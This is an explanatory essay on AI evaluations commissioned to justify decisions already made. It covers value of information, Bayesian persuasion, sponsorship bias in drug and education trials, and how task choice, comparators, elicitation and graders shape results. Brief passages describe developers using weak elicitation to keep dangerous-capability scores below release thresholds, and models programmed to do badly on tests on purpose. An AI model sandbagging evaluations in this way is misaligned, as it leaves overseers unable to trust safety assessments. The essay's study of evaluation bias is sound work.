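# When AI evaluations are commissioned to justify a decision already made

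## What it means to evaluate after deciding

Organisations sometimes order an evaluation after they have decided to buy an AI system, replace staff with it or release it, so that they have evidence to justify the choice. The practice is much older than AI. In 2010 Katherine Barrett and Richard Greene, who write about performance measurement in American government, reported a story from a friend who worked in a popular government-funded programme. The programme's measures of success had been inadequate, and several government leaders who wanted to end its funding introduced a more ambitious system of evaluations to prove that it did not work. The agency kept its funding. Patton, in *MISUSE*, a survey of how people abuse evaluations, counts this as "legitimative" use, in which findings serve to support a decision made before the evaluation began. The anecdote is second-hand and does not show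 how common the practice is, but the new evaluations, though ordered for a bad reason, may well have measured the programme better than the old ones did.

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, how it behaves or what effect its use has. The commissioner is the person or body that orders the evaluation and usually pays for it. The evaluator carries it out, and may work inside or outside the commissioner's organisation. When an outside body tests a developer's model or checks its claims, the work is usually called third-party assessment. Many evaluations use a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Others track what happens when people use a system at work. In either case, somebody has to choose a comparator, which is what the system is compared with, such as another system, the current staff or no tool at all. They also have to decide how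 much elicitation to do, which is the effort put into getting a model's best performance through prompts, tools, repeated attempts and further training. Finally, they have to choose what to publish. Leaving results out because of what they show is called selective reporting.

A commissioner's wishes can influence the evaluation at any of these points, and the evaluator may have reasons to allow it. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) notes that evaluators may face a conflict of interest when they take money from the companies whose systems they test, or sell them other services. The sponsorship effect is the measured tendency of studies to favour the interested party that paid for them.

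### Making, informing and supporting a decision

Decision-based evidence making is the gathering of evidence to support a decision already made. *Is Decision-Based Evidence Making Necessarily Bad?* (Tingling and Brydon, MIT Sloan Management Review, 2010) distinguishes three uses of evidence: to make a decision, to inform it or to support it. A hospital uses evidence to make a decision if it signs with whichever AI system scores highest on a test chosen beforehand. If its managers weigh the scores against the budget and their own experience, the scores inform the decision. If they chose the system in March and ordered the test in April to satisfy the board, the scores support the decision.

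Peter Tingling and Michael Brydon, both business professors, thought that many managers believe they base their decisions on evidence but actually collect it to support choices they have already made. Their article in MIT Sloan Management Review describes a large North American financial institution that was considering a new e-mail system. The firm had reviewed the main vendors' products twice, and both reviews had recommended staying with the existing supplier. The head of a small, profitable and influential division still wanted to switch, because the other product would work better with a specialised tool that only his division used. This was a legitimate reason, and the earlier reviews may have given it too little weight. But any further review would have started from one executive's preference, and everyone working on it would have known what he hoped to read. Tingling and Brydon found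 that subordinates shape evidence to fit what they think their leaders expect, so a preference like his can affect a review even if nobody gives an order.

Critics call this practice in government policy-based evidence making. Rebecca Boden and Debbie Epstein wrote of "policy-based evidence" in 2006, and later that year the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee told ministers not to commission research to justify a policy they had already agreed. The best-known illustration comes from Anne Glover, then chief scientific adviser to the European Commission. In her example, a commissioner decides over the weekend that the EU should ban credit cards because they lead to personal debt, and on Monday asks the head of the department for evidence that they do. In a fuller version on the blog Velvet Glove, Iron Fist (2014), the staff may resist at first, but in the end "they will do exactly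 what they're asked". The columnist James Delingpole quotes Glover as saying that outside consulting firms that "want repeat business" will not look for evidence that the idea is crazy.

Glover made up the example to illustrate a mechanism, so it isn't evidence of a real case. It is useful because nobody in it needs to lie. Some people do run up credit card debts, and a diligent official could collect many true reports of this. The problem is that the request was to find evidence for the claim, when it should have been to find out whether the claim is true.

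### What the evaluation is worth to the decision

Decision theory offers a test for whether an evaluation can help with a choice. Ask which result would lead the commissioner to act differently. If no possible result would, the evaluation is worth nothing to that decision, whatever it is worth as justification. As a formula:

*value of the evaluation = expected payoff of what the commissioner will do after seeing the result − expected payoff of what the commissioner would do without it*

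Suppose a hospital is considering buying an AI system that drafts clinical notes. It thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the system works. Buying would gain the hospital £300,000 if the system works and lose it £500,000 if not. The expected gain from buying is £60,000 (0.7 × 300,000 − 0.3 × 500,000), so without further evidence the hospital buys. Suppose it could first run a trial that passes 90 per cent of systems that work and 30 per cent of those that do not. If it buys only after a pass, its expected gain is £144,000 (0.7 × 0.9 × 300,000 − 0.3 × 0.3 × 500,000). The trial is therefore worth £84,000 to the hospital, before the cost of running it.

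If the hospital has already signed and cannot get out of the contract, it will have the system whether or not the system passes the trial. The expected payoff stays at £60,000, so the trial adds nothing to the decision to buy.

An evaluation also has no value to the decision if the hospital is entirely willing to listen but the trial is so easy that every system passes. A pass then carries no information, and the hospital does what it would have done anyway. Lempert (2010) describes evaluations of this kind that test, in effect, whether a transfer of money makes the recipient richer on receipt, which it always does. An outsider who reads the final report will usually find it easier to detect a test that every system passes than an unwillingness to listen.

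The formula applies to one decision at a time. A trial that comes too late for the purchase can still help the hospital decide which wards should use the system, how to train staff, or whether to renew in two years, and another hospital that has not yet decided may learn more from it than the one that paid. The moment of decision is also not always easy to find. In *Evaluation for Decisions*, a 1987 address to the American Evaluation Association, Weiss described how small steps in many offices close off options until only one course of action is left, which people recognise as a decision only in retrospect. A company that has trained its staff on one vendor's tool and told its investors about the savings may never have held a meeting to choose that tool. Asking what result would have changed the plan is therefore a better way to judge whether an evaluation came too late than checking the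 date on the contract, and it works even when the decision was gradual.

### Why organisations pay for it anyway

Martha Feldman and James March, two scholars of organisations, pointed out in their 1981 paper *Information in Organizations as Signal and Symbol* that organisations constantly acquire information that cannot affect what they do, which a simple theory of rational choice would not predict. People in them, according to a passage quoted in Eight to Late's *The unspoken life of information in organisations* (2012), "ask for reports and do not read them" and "act first and receive requested information later". One reason is that managers know some of their decisions will look wrong afterwards, so they try to anticipate everything and gather more information than they can use. People also collect information to push positions they favour, and their listeners know this and learn to distrust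 what they hear. But Feldman and March put the most weight on symbolism. Where a culture expects good decisions to rest on facts, a thick report signals competence and reassures superiors, whether or not anyone used it.

Carol Weiss, who spent much of her career studying what happens to evaluations after they are delivered, applied the same point to public programmes. She told her audience that officials have an interest in commissioning studies because doing so shows colleagues and the public that they are good decision makers. She also warned that a study which tries to supply the one best answer often becomes "ammunition" in a contest inside the organisation. Her earlier paper, *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, lists seven ways of using research, according to AcaWiki's summary. In political use, decision makers have already taken a position that new findings are unlikely to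 change, and research helps whichever side it supports. In tactical use, the findings hardly matter, and an agency funds research to deflect criticism or works with well-known researchers for the prestige. Later scholars added symbolic use. The National Research Council's *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012) describes this as an organisation gathering information not to learn from it, but only to win others over to a settled position or to delay action.

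Money is behind much of this. *Evaluative Research*, Suchman's early textbook on assessing social programmes, starts from the premise that the people who run a programme must attempt an evaluation if they want the support they need. Leeuw and Pleger (2023), in *Evaluation Capture, Evaluator Resilience, and the Need for Competencies of Evaluators*, suggest that bureaucracies come to run evaluations to reduce reputational risk for managers and sponsors, while evaluators, who depend on contracts for their income, have reason to want as many evaluations as possible. Neither party is behaving irrationally. The hospital's late trial cannot affect the purchase, but it may be very useful to the manager who has to defend the purchase if the system fails.

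### Four situations that look alike

From outside, a report that appears after a decision and agrees with it could have come about in very different ways.

An evaluation commissioned to justify a decision already made could be fraudulent, with findings that somebody invented or altered. Patton quotes the evaluation scholar Marvin Alkin on the evaluator who gives in to a decision maker and changes negative results. Fraud is the easiest case to condemn and probably a poor model for the other cases, because it requires someone willing to falsify a document.

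In motivated design, every number in the report is accurate, but the commissioner or the evaluator picked the question, the comparator or the tasks in a way that favoured the answer they wanted. For example, comparing an AI system with a badly run call centre can produce a true finding that the system performed better. Some of the people involved may not notice what they are doing, and a check for false data won't detect it.

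An organisation can make a choice provisionally and then test it honestly. If the hospital's contract lets it leave after ninety days, and its managers would leave after a bad trial, the evaluation has value even though it follows the decision and everyone hopes for a pass. Outsiders cannot know whether the managers would leave, which is one reason to preregister the evaluation by recording the question, method, analysis and decision rule with a time stamp before anyone sees results.

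Finally, the law may require an evaluation regardless of what the organisation has decided. Under the EU AI Act, as Dave and colleagues mention, companies whose general-purpose models carry systemic risk must test those models by standardised methods. A company that does this after deciding to launch is not necessarily looking for an excuse. But an evaluation can satisfy a legal requirement and still be motivated design. Patton describes how American federal programmes responded to a compulsory 25-question rating that could affect their budgets. A programme director would ask the evaluator only how to raise the score.

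### When supporting evidence is legitimate

Tingling and Brydon did not think it was always bad to use evidence to support a decision already made. In their view, managers face problems in different contexts, and some contexts require evidence to be used this way rather than as the basis for the decision. If organisations are going to do this anyway, it is sensible to know when it is happening and limit the damage.

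Evaluating after deciding has some justification, since people can decide well on grounds other than evidence and then have to explain themselves to those who must carry the decision out. In Europolitics' *Interview with Anne Glover*, Glover grants that governments may decide for economic, political or ethical reasons. She objects when officials blame a lack of evidence although the evidence is sufficient and the real reason lies elsewhere; "there needs to be transparency and honesty about that". The National Research Council adds a more practical defence. When one side argues from evidence, its opponents find it harder to ignore that evidence or leave it unchallenged, so "my science versus your science" at least brings science into the debate.

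The e-mail case shows the limits of the defence. If the division head had said that the firm would switch because his division needed the integration, he could have attached a study of what the change would cost and how to manage it. The study would have supported a decision already taken without misleading any reader. If the firm had instead issued a third comparison of vendors in which his favourite came out ahead, staff would have mistaken the comparison for the reason, even if every figure in it were correct, and the actual reason would have stayed hidden. In a chapter of Rousseau's *The Oxford Handbook of Evidence-Based Management*, Gerard Hodgkinson warns of this risk, which he calls an "illusion of rationality" that hides differences of purpose and power among the people a decision affects.

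Supporting evidence, then, seems defensible when it would still persuade an audience that knew the decision came first, though much of it would not. The finding that subordinates slant evidence to please their leaders further weakens Tingling and Brydon's defence, because a leader who sincerely offers a report as fair support may not know how it came to be so favourable. The National Research Council's argument is also incomplete, because it depends on opponents being able to respond. Adversarial review, meaning scrutiny by people who have reason to find fault with the conclusion, requires access to the system and its data, and the call-centre worker whose job is at stake will rarely have access to either.

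How an evaluator should respond is less clear. Leeuw and Pleger want evaluators to refuse work whose purpose is largely bureaucratic or symbolic. Refusing protects the evaluator's integrity, but the commissioner can hire somebody else, and a study commissioned for show might still have found something. An evaluator who instead insisted that the report state what the commissioner had already decided, and when, would give up less and tell readers more.

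### Wanting a high score, wanting a low one

It is natural to picture the motive as a wish for good marks, and often it is. A vendor wants its product to win. An executive who has announced savings from automation wants the system to match the people it replaces, or at least wants AI to be the accepted explanation for the cuts. (AI washing, as used here, is attributing job cuts to AI when other causes explain them better.)

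But the leaders in Barrett and Greene's story wanted a bad result, and people who commission AI evaluations can want one too. A department that does not want a new tool can test it on the hardest cases, without training the people using it. Developers of the most advanced models have tied their release decisions to capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which they have said they will add safeguards or hold a model back. A developer that wants to release a model has reason to prefer a score below the threshold, and weak elicitation is one way to get it. The score may then go into a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. The same company can therefore want its model to score high on a coding benchmark and low on a test of weapons knowledge, and put more effort into getting good performance on the coding benchmark.

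The conclusion may still be true. The programme that those leaders wanted to close may have been ineffective, and a model that scores low on a half-hearted test of dangerous abilities may lack them. A hospital that arranges for the note-drafting system to pass will publish a correct verdict if the system is good, but it would have published the same verdict if the system were bad.

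## How much a sponsored result should change a reader's mind

A pass that a bad system could also have earned is weak evidence, but it is still evidence. Its strength depends on how often bad systems pass. Bayes' rule, the standard rule in probability for revising a belief in the light of new evidence, turns this into a calculation:

*odds that the system is good after a pass = odds before the test × (chance that a good system passes ÷ chance that a bad system passes)*

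Suppose the hospital is considering a second note-drafting system, about which it knows less, and thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that it is good enough, or odds of 1 to 1. A neutral test passes 90 per cent of good systems and 20 per cent of bad ones, so a pass multiplies the odds by 4.5 and raises the probability to 82 per cent. Suppose instead that the vendor pays for the test and picks an easier one, which passes 98 per cent of good systems and 60 per cent of bad ones. A pass then multiplies the odds by only 1.6 and raises the probability to 62 per cent.

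The vendor's test has some value, and most of the systems that pass it are good. The hospital goes wrong only if it treats the pass as a result from the neutral test and puts the chance that the system is good at 82 per cent instead of 62.

A fail on the easier test lowers the probability to 5 per cent, compared with 11 per cent for a fail on the neutral test, because the easier test fails only 2 per cent of good systems. Results that go against the sponsor's interest therefore usually deserve more weight than results that favour it, though the last row of the table shows the limits of this rule.

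| Test | Good systems that pass | Bad systems that pass | Probability of a good system after a pass | After a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 90% | 20% | 82% | 11% |
| Lenient | 98% | 60% | 62% | 5% |
| Almost everything passes | 98% | 95% | 51% | 29% |

When almost every system passes a test, the few failures are mostly accidents, so even an embarrassing result is weak evidence about the system. An adverse result carries extra weight when good systems pass the test easily but a fair share of bad ones fail.

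The reader also has to know which result the commissioner wanted, since a developer may hope that its model scores low on a test of a dangerous ability. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the model has the ability. A test with weak elicitation might detect it in 40 per cent of the models that have it and wrongly report it in 1 per cent of those that do not. If this test finds nothing, the probability falls only to 38 per cent. A thorough test that detects the ability in 90 per cent of the models that have it, and wrongly reports it in 5 per cent of those that do not, would lower the probability to about 10 per cent if it found nothing. But if the weak test does find the ability, the probability rises to 98 per cent.

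Readers often have only the headline and can't tell whether the test was neutral or lenient. A reader who thinks the two equally likely should raise their confidence from 50 per cent to 70 per cent after a pass. The sponsor's name matters because it is a clue to the pass rates, which readers rarely know. A reader who knew both rates exactly and trusted the report to be complete would not need the name.

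### Persuading someone who knows the test is slanted

A sponsor can gain by slanting a test even if it discloses that it chose the test and the audience discounts the result. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) proved this in *Bayesian Persuasion*. In their example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, and a judge wants to decide correctly. Both know that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor decides what to investigate, including whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to order, but the law requires him to report everything he finds.

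With no investigation, the judge always acquits, because innocence is more likely than guilt. With a perfect investigation, she convicts only the 30 per cent of defendants who are guilty. The prosecutor does better with an investigation that, out of 100 defendants, points to guilt for all 30 who are guilty and for 30 of the 70 who are innocent. When it points to guilt, the judge works out that the chance of guilt is 50 per cent, and she convicts because the model breaks ties in the prosecutor's favour. She therefore convicts 60 per cent of defendants, even though she knows that only 30 per cent are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

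Hearing the evidence also doesn't make her decisions more accurate. She decides 70 cases in 100 correctly, 40 acquittals and 30 convictions, but she would also have got 70 right by acquitting everyone. By the previous section's test, the investigation was worth nothing to her decision, although it changed her verdict in most cases.

The same reasoning applies to the hospital. With the same £300,000 gain and £500,000 loss as before, buying is worthwhile for the hospital only if the system has at least a 62.5 per cent chance of working. Before any test the chance is 50 per cent, so it would not buy. The best test for the vendor passes every good system and 60 per cent of bad ones. A pass then raises the chance to 62.5 per cent, just enough for the hospital to buy. The vendor makes a sale 80 per cent of the time, and the hospital's expected gain is zero (0.5 × 300,000 − 0.3 × 500,000). The neutral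 test would have been worth £85,000 to the hospital.

The slant depends on how much proof the buyer demands. If the hospital would buy only when 80 per cent sure that the system is good, the vendor's ideal test could pass no more than a quarter of bad systems. A buyer therefore gets a more informative test by setting a high standard before the vendor picks the test, and keeping to it. If the hospital is already 70 per cent sure and that is enough for it to buy, the vendor has no reason to offer evidence. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that, in general, a sender gains nothing from offering evidence if the audience would already take the sender's preferred action.

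These results assume a very capable judge, who starts from the same beliefs as the prosecutor, revises them by Bayes' rule without error, and knows exactly which investigation he chose. *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) covers the case where the two start from different beliefs. The results also assume that the prosecutor reports truthfully, though Kamenica and Gentzkow show that this can be relaxed. If the judge knows what he investigated and can verify whatever he discloses, he does no better when he may withhold findings, presumably because she treats his silence as bad news.

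Kamenica and Gentzkow think the assumptions roughly fit prosecutors, who must hand over evidence that favours the accused, and drug companies, which must register their trials before enrolling patients. They also fit a soft drink maker that runs a public taste test. They fit less well when a buyer reads a vendor's report without knowing which tasks the vendor considered, which prompts it tried or what else it measured. The prosecutor's gain in the model is the most anyone can get from a rational audience. A prosecutor could gain more from a credulous judge, who would take every report of guilt at face value and convict everyone the prosecutor chose to accuse.

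### The measured effect in medicine

Since the mid-1990s, medical researchers have been measuring how far sponsors use this freedom. Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017) pooled this work in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review for Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence. The review covers 75 papers, which together compared more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

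Studies sponsored by the manufacturer reported favourable efficacy results 1.27 times as often as other studies (95 per cent confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and favourable overall conclusions 1.34 times as often (1.19 to 1.51). If half of the other studies report favourable efficacy results, a ratio of 1.27 means that about 64 per cent of sponsored ones do. The reviewers rated the evidence as moderate quality for efficacy results and low quality for conclusions. They had only four papers on harms, and the interval, from 0.64 to 2.93, is too wide to show whether sponsorship makes favourable results more or less common.

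Lundh and colleagues found no difference between sponsored and other trials in how they generated random sequences, concealed the allocation of patients, followed patients up or selected outcomes to report. Sponsored trials were satisfactorily blinded, meaning that people were kept from knowing who received which treatment, 1.25 times as often. But their conclusions agreed with their results only 0.83 times as often. Reading only the results therefore avoids some of the slant, but not all of it, because the results were more favourable too. The reviewers' explanation is an industry bias that standard checklists for risk of bias do not detect. If they are right, checking that an evaluation is technically competent is not enough to rule out bias.

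Other reviews have reported larger numbers. *Pharmaceutical industry sponsorship and research outcome and quality* (2003) reported that sponsored studies had about four times the odds of favouring the sponsor that other studies had. If half of independent studies are favourable, those odds mean that 80 per cent of sponsored studies are, which is only 1.6 times as many. The review also found no sign of poorer methods in industry-funded work.

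The pattern extends beyond drug research to nutrition. *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?* (Katan, 2007) discusses an analysis by Lesser and colleagues of 206 publications on milk, soft drinks and fruit juice. The odds of a favourable finding were four to eight times higher when the drink's manufacturer paid for the study. None of the 16 intervention studies funded entirely by industry had an unfavourable result, compared with seven of the 19 with mixed or no industry funding.

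A ratio like 1.27 can't serve as a standard discount, because whether sponsorship should make a reader more or less confident in a result depends on why sponsored results are better. In the hospital example, where half of all systems are good, the neutral test passes 55 per cent of them. Suppose sponsored evaluations pass 1.27 times as many, or 70 per cent. If sponsors achieve this with easier tests, which pass, say, 98 per cent of good systems and 42 per cent of bad ones, a pass should leave the reader 70 per cent confident that the system is good, down from 82 per cent with the neutral test. If sponsors instead use the neutral test but put forward better systems, 71 per cent of which are good, a pass should raise the reader's confidence to 92 per cent.

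### Better products, winnable questions and missing trials

Companies might mainly sponsor trials of products they have good reason to think effective. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) tests this by comparing trials that pitted the same drugs against each other but had different funders. Wyeth, which made the antidepressant Effexor, was the sole funder of 14 trials comparing it with Eli Lilly's Prozac. Effexor came out ahead in 12 of those trials, but in only one of three with other funding. All of these trials were double-blind and randomised.

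Oostrom assembled 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics and compared trials that tested the same pair of drugs. A drug did better by 0.17 standard deviations when its own manufacturer was involved. The average advantage over the other arm of a trial was 0.35 standard deviations, so the drug looked about 49 per cent more effective. For example, in trials sponsored by paroxetine's maker, 47 per cent of patients responded to paroxetine and 31 per cent to placebo. In the other trials, 25 per cent responded to paroxetine and 23 per cent to placebo.

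Oostrom found that companies test drugs that are more effective than those other researchers test, and that they choose weaker comparators. Neither practice can explain a gap between trials of the same two drugs. Timing might explain it, since manufacturers tend to run the earlier trials, and a drug approved on a lucky result will look worse later. But when Oostrom looked only at trials after approval, the effect fell just slightly, to about 0.15. It drops more, to 0.10, when larger trials are given more weight, and for antipsychotics alone it is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

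Most of the sponsorship effect seems to come from trials that companies ran and did not publish. Better results for a sponsored drug went with a higher chance of publication, but the link was weak for other drugs. Oostrom found results in the dataset for only 23 per cent of 163 registered antidepressant trials. If the missing trials resemble the unpublished ones that came to light, including them would remove between half and nine-tenths of the sponsorship effect, depending on how many are missing. These estimates have large standard errors. Differences in dose, length, enrolment and the kinds of patients recruited accounted for about 4 per cent of the effect, but the share could be as high as 45 per cent, and Oostrom could not observe every feature of a trial's design.

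This helps explain the Cochrane result. Readers can use a checklist to find faults in published trials, but not to detect unpublished ones. Those missing trials matter more than readers may expect. Suppose a vendor runs the neutral test four times, independently, and the system passes once. A reader who sees only the pass will be 82 per cent confident in the system, but should be less than 1 per cent confident after seeing all four results.

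Sponsors may also choose questions that they expect to be answered in their favour. In a noninferiority trial, the company has to show only that its drug is not worse than a rival by more than a set margin. *Head-to-head randomized trials are mostly industry sponsored* reports that 55 of 57 industry-funded noninferiority or equivalence trials had the result the sponsor wanted. The count alone can't show whether the trials were too easy or companies entered only drugs that earlier work had shown to be good enough, which would be a sensible use of money and patients. Either way, a reader who already expected the drug to pass learns little from the result. The same is true when an AI vendor shows that its system is "no worse than current staff" within a generous margin.

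### Developers' studies in education

Schools buying teaching programmes are in some ways more like organisations buying AI than doctors prescribing drugs are. Under US federal law, some struggling schools can get improvement money only if they choose programmes that have shown positive effects in tests, so developers have a strong reason to obtain favourable studies.

Wolf, Morrison and colleagues (2020), in *Effect Sizes Larger in Developer-Commissioned Studies than in Independent Studies*, compared studies from the What Works Clearinghouse, a federal collection of research that meets set quality standards. Within the same programme, studies that the developer carried out or paid for found average effects 1.7 times as large as independent studies did. At that ratio, an independent estimate of 0.10 standard deviations would correspond to a developer estimate of 0.17.

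An earlier draft, described by The Hechinger Report, compared 96 independent studies with 73 that had a link to the developer. Only 18 programmes had studies of both kinds. For those programmes, the developers' results were about 80 per cent higher than the independent ones, compared with about 70 per cent in the published version. The figure should be treated as approximate, because it rests on few programmes and changed between drafts.

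The researchers adjusted for features that tend to produce large effects, such as small samples, younger pupils and one-to-one tutoring. In their abstract, in the online collection *Methodological Features and Effect Sizes*, they write that the developers' programmes were "not simply more effective" than the others. The comparison within programmes is the best support for that, but it doesn't rule out that developers delivered their own programmes better, perhaps by training teachers more thoroughly. In that case the larger benefit would be real, but a school without the developer's help might not get it.

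Rebecca Wolf and colleagues found some signs that developers bury disappointing studies, and Wolf told The Hechinger Report she suspected that they "brand a failed trial a 'pilot' and file it away". Timothy Shanahan, a reading specialist, recalled a study whose researchers dropped struggling pupils from the treatment group when they did not finish the programme, but kept similar pupils in the comparison group. Paying for a study does not by itself have these effects. *A framework for learning from null results* points out that some commissioned education studies do not have this problem because they are published whatever the result. Unlike a government department that must publish, a developer can see the result before deciding whether to publish.

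Who made the test matters too. Betsy Wolf and Erica Harbatkin examined 1,553 effect sizes from 373 studies in the same clearinghouse. As EdCentral explains, they separated broad and narrow tests made by independent bodies from tests made by the programme's developer or the study's own researchers. Effects were larger on the tests made by people with a stake in the programme. Gilbert and Soland (2026), in *Mechanisms of Effect Size Differences Between Researcher Developed and Independently Developed Outcomes*, report that Wolf and Harbatkin's results do not suggest that the gap comes from differences in study quality, in the pupils or in how faithfully schools carried out the programmes. An earlier analysis of 645 studies by Cheung and Slavin found effects roughly twice as large on measures that experimenters made themselves.

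There is also an innocent explanation for the gap. A programme that teaches fractions should raise scores on a fractions test more than on a general mathematics exam, and the general exam may miss a real benefit. The problem arises when a test fits the programme so closely that the gain appears nowhere else. Gilbert and Soland looked for signs of this in pupils' answers to individual questions, using 54 effect sizes from 32 randomised trials. If a few closely matched questions produced the advantage, the benefit should vary a lot from question to question. Effects were larger where the benefit varied more, but allowing for this variation reduced the gap between the two kinds of test only from 0.14 standard deviations to 0.12, leaving most of it unexplained. A buyer who cares about performance on an independent measure should still ask for results on one, whatever causes the gap.

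### Applying the figures to AI

None of these figures comes from AI evaluations, so using 1.27 or 1.7 to correct an AI vendor's claims would be guesswork. They show that an interested party's involvement can shift results noticeably even in fields with randomised trials, established outcome measures and outside reviewers. The shift may be larger in AI, because an evaluator can choose among many tasks, prompts and tools, and can cheaply rerun a test if the first result disappoints. Oostrom, by comparison, cites an average cost of $35 million for a late-stage drug trial. But outsiders can often rerun a public benchmark on a released model in a few days, far faster than anyone can repeat a drug trial, and a vendor that expects others to check has less to gain from a flattering score.

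A comparable estimate would need a design like Oostrom's, in which evaluations with different funders compare the same two systems on the same task, using the same outcome measure. The versions would have to match exactly. Otherwise, if a developer tested an updated model months after an independent group tested the old one, the improvement would look like a sponsorship effect. The researchers would also need to find unpublished evaluations.

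Researchers measuring sponsorship bias in AI evaluations would have to record which result each sponsor wanted. In drug trials, that is nearly always a better result for the sponsor's drug. AI developers usually want high scores on coding benchmarks but low scores on tests of dangerous abilities, so a study that pooled the two could find an average sponsorship effect close to zero even if developers had slanted both.

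## Design choices that settle the result in advance

A commissioner who wants a particular answer can largely secure it through the design of an evaluation, before anyone runs a test. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) breaks an evaluation into parts that include its objective, its tasks, the version and settings of the system, the prompts, the grader, the metric and the baselines. Each part requires a choice, and several options are usually defensible. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reviews about 100 publications that criticise benchmarks and concludes that no benchmark is neutral, because each depends on value judgements as well as technical decisions.

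An invented example, with made-up figures throughout, shows the effect of each choice. A company is considering using an AI system on its support desk, which receives 1,000 tickets a month.

| Tickets | Number | Staff time each | Total staff time | AI resolves | Staff time those tickets would have taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 600 | 10 min | 6,000 min | 90% (540) | 5,400 min |
| Moderate | 300 | 20 min | 6,000 min | 60% (180) | 3,600 min |
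| Hard | 100 | 60 min | 6,000 min | 20% (20) | 1,200 min |
| All | 1,000 | | 18,000 min | 74% (740) | 10,200 min |

### The question and the sample of tasks

The AI can resolve 90 per cent of the company's routine tickets and 74 per cent of all its tickets, so the result depends on which group the company asks about. A vendor would prefer the question about routine tickets, and could reasonably say that the product is meant for them. But a manager who took "90 per cent" as a forecast of savings would be badly wrong. Routine tickets take up only a third of staff time, so giving them all to the AI would free at most 30 per cent of staff time.

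An opponent of the purchase could test the AI only on hard tickets and report a 20 per cent resolution rate. A subtler opponent could draw 100 tickets of each kind and truthfully describe the sample as balanced. The AI would resolve 170 of the 300, or 57 per cent, because hard tickets make up a third of this sample but only a tenth of those the desk receives.

A commissioner can also order a test of what a system can do and present it as a test of what happens when people use it. Carro and colleagues' framework covers capability evaluations and excludes impact evaluations, which measure the effect of a system in real use. The 74 per cent is a capability result, so it doesn't show whether customers are happier or the desk is cheaper to run.

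Research on programming assistants shows how much the choice of task matters. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, describe an experiment by Peng and colleagues that found a 56 per cent speed-up from AI. The developers had to write a very basic web server that would pass automatic tests they could see. Becker and colleagues object that little real software work looks like this, and that the AI had probably been trained on many similar programs. At Google, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, gave 96 of the company's engineers a more complex task of the kind they might do at work. They estimated that three AI features cut the time by about 21 per cent, with a wide margin of error, and warned against assuming that the figure would hold for other tools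 or later dates.

Setting everyone the same task is cheap and makes people's times comparable, so it is not evidence of an ulterior motive. But a buyer still needs to know how closely the task resembles the work in question.

### The comparator

Suppose the AI resolves 74 per cent of the support desk's tickets, while the old chatbot resolves 50 per cent and the staff resolve 92 per cent at first contact. The vendor can correctly report that the AI beats the old chatbot by 24 percentage points, and the staff can correctly reply that it falls 18 points short of the people it might replace. Which comparison matters depends on what the company would do if it didn't buy the AI.

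A robotics test published by Anthropic shows how the choice of baseline can affect a result. Claude Opus 4.7 repeated tasks that two human teams had done earlier, one with Claude's help and one without. On the four tasks that both teams had completed, the model took less than ten minutes in total. It was 37.7 times as fast as the team without Claude and 18.9 times as fast as the team with it. Anthropic reported both numbers, but someone who quoted only the larger would double the model's apparent advantage by comparing it with people who had no AI.

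Drug trials are a well-known example of how sponsors can influence a result by choosing the comparison. *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (Heres, Davis and colleagues, 2006) examined 42 reports of trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs directly with each other. Drug companies had sponsored 33 of them. Raters who did not know the sponsor scored the abstracts, and the overall outcome favoured the sponsor's drug in 90 per cent of the sponsored studies. Trials of the same two drugs could therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on which company had paid.

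Heres and colleagues looked for explanations in the full reports and found possible sources of bias in the doses, how quickly doctors raised them, the choice of patients, the statistics and the wording of the findings. For example, a rival drug looks weak if patients get too little of it and causes more side effects if they get too much. In one trial sponsored by olanzapine's manufacturer, olanzapine and risperidone did not differ on 21 of 25 measures of efficacy, but the abstract stressed that olanzapine worked better. The two authors who searched for these problems knew who had sponsored each trial, so they may have been quicker to find fault with some than with others.

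*A Meta-Analysis of Head-to-Head Comparisons of Second-Generation Antipsychotics* later supported two of the three sponsors' claims in the circle. It pooled 78 studies with 13,558 participants, leaving out trials in which people knew who was taking which drug. On the main symptom scale, olanzapine did better than risperidone, and risperidone did better than quetiapine. The third claim, that quetiapine did better than olanzapine, was the reverse of the pooled result. Pooling cannot remove every bias in the original trials, however.

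### Elicitation and the grader

For an AI vendor, the equivalent of the dose is elicitation. The support-desk AI achieves the results in the table when it can search the company's help pages and customer records. Without that access, it might resolve 70 per cent of routine tickets, 30 per cent of moderate ones and 10 per cent of hard ones, or 52 per cent overall. An opponent could test it without access and cite privacy as the reason, perhaps sincerely.

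A vendor can also raise a model's score by spending far more on computing than most customers would. Eriksson and colleagues mention an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars to get a high score on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract puzzles. The score may be a fair measure of what the model can do at its best, but a customer with an ordinary budget should not expect the same performance. Eriksson and colleagues also cite work showing that developers can program models to deliberately do badly on tests. In safety tests, the number of attempts a model gets can affect the result.

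Evaluators should set up the comparator as carefully as they set up the AI. If the AI can search the help pages while the staff in the trial work from memory, the test measures access to the help pages as much as it measures the AI.

Then someone has to decide what counts as success. The 74 per cent assumes a supervisor who reads each answer and judges whether it solved the problem. A vendor could instead count a ticket as resolved if the customer does not write back within a day. If half the customers with bad answers give up without writing back, the rate rises to 87 per cent. An opponent could appoint a supervisor who also rejects answers that don't follow the company's house style. If that removes one in five of the good answers, the rate falls to 59 per cent.

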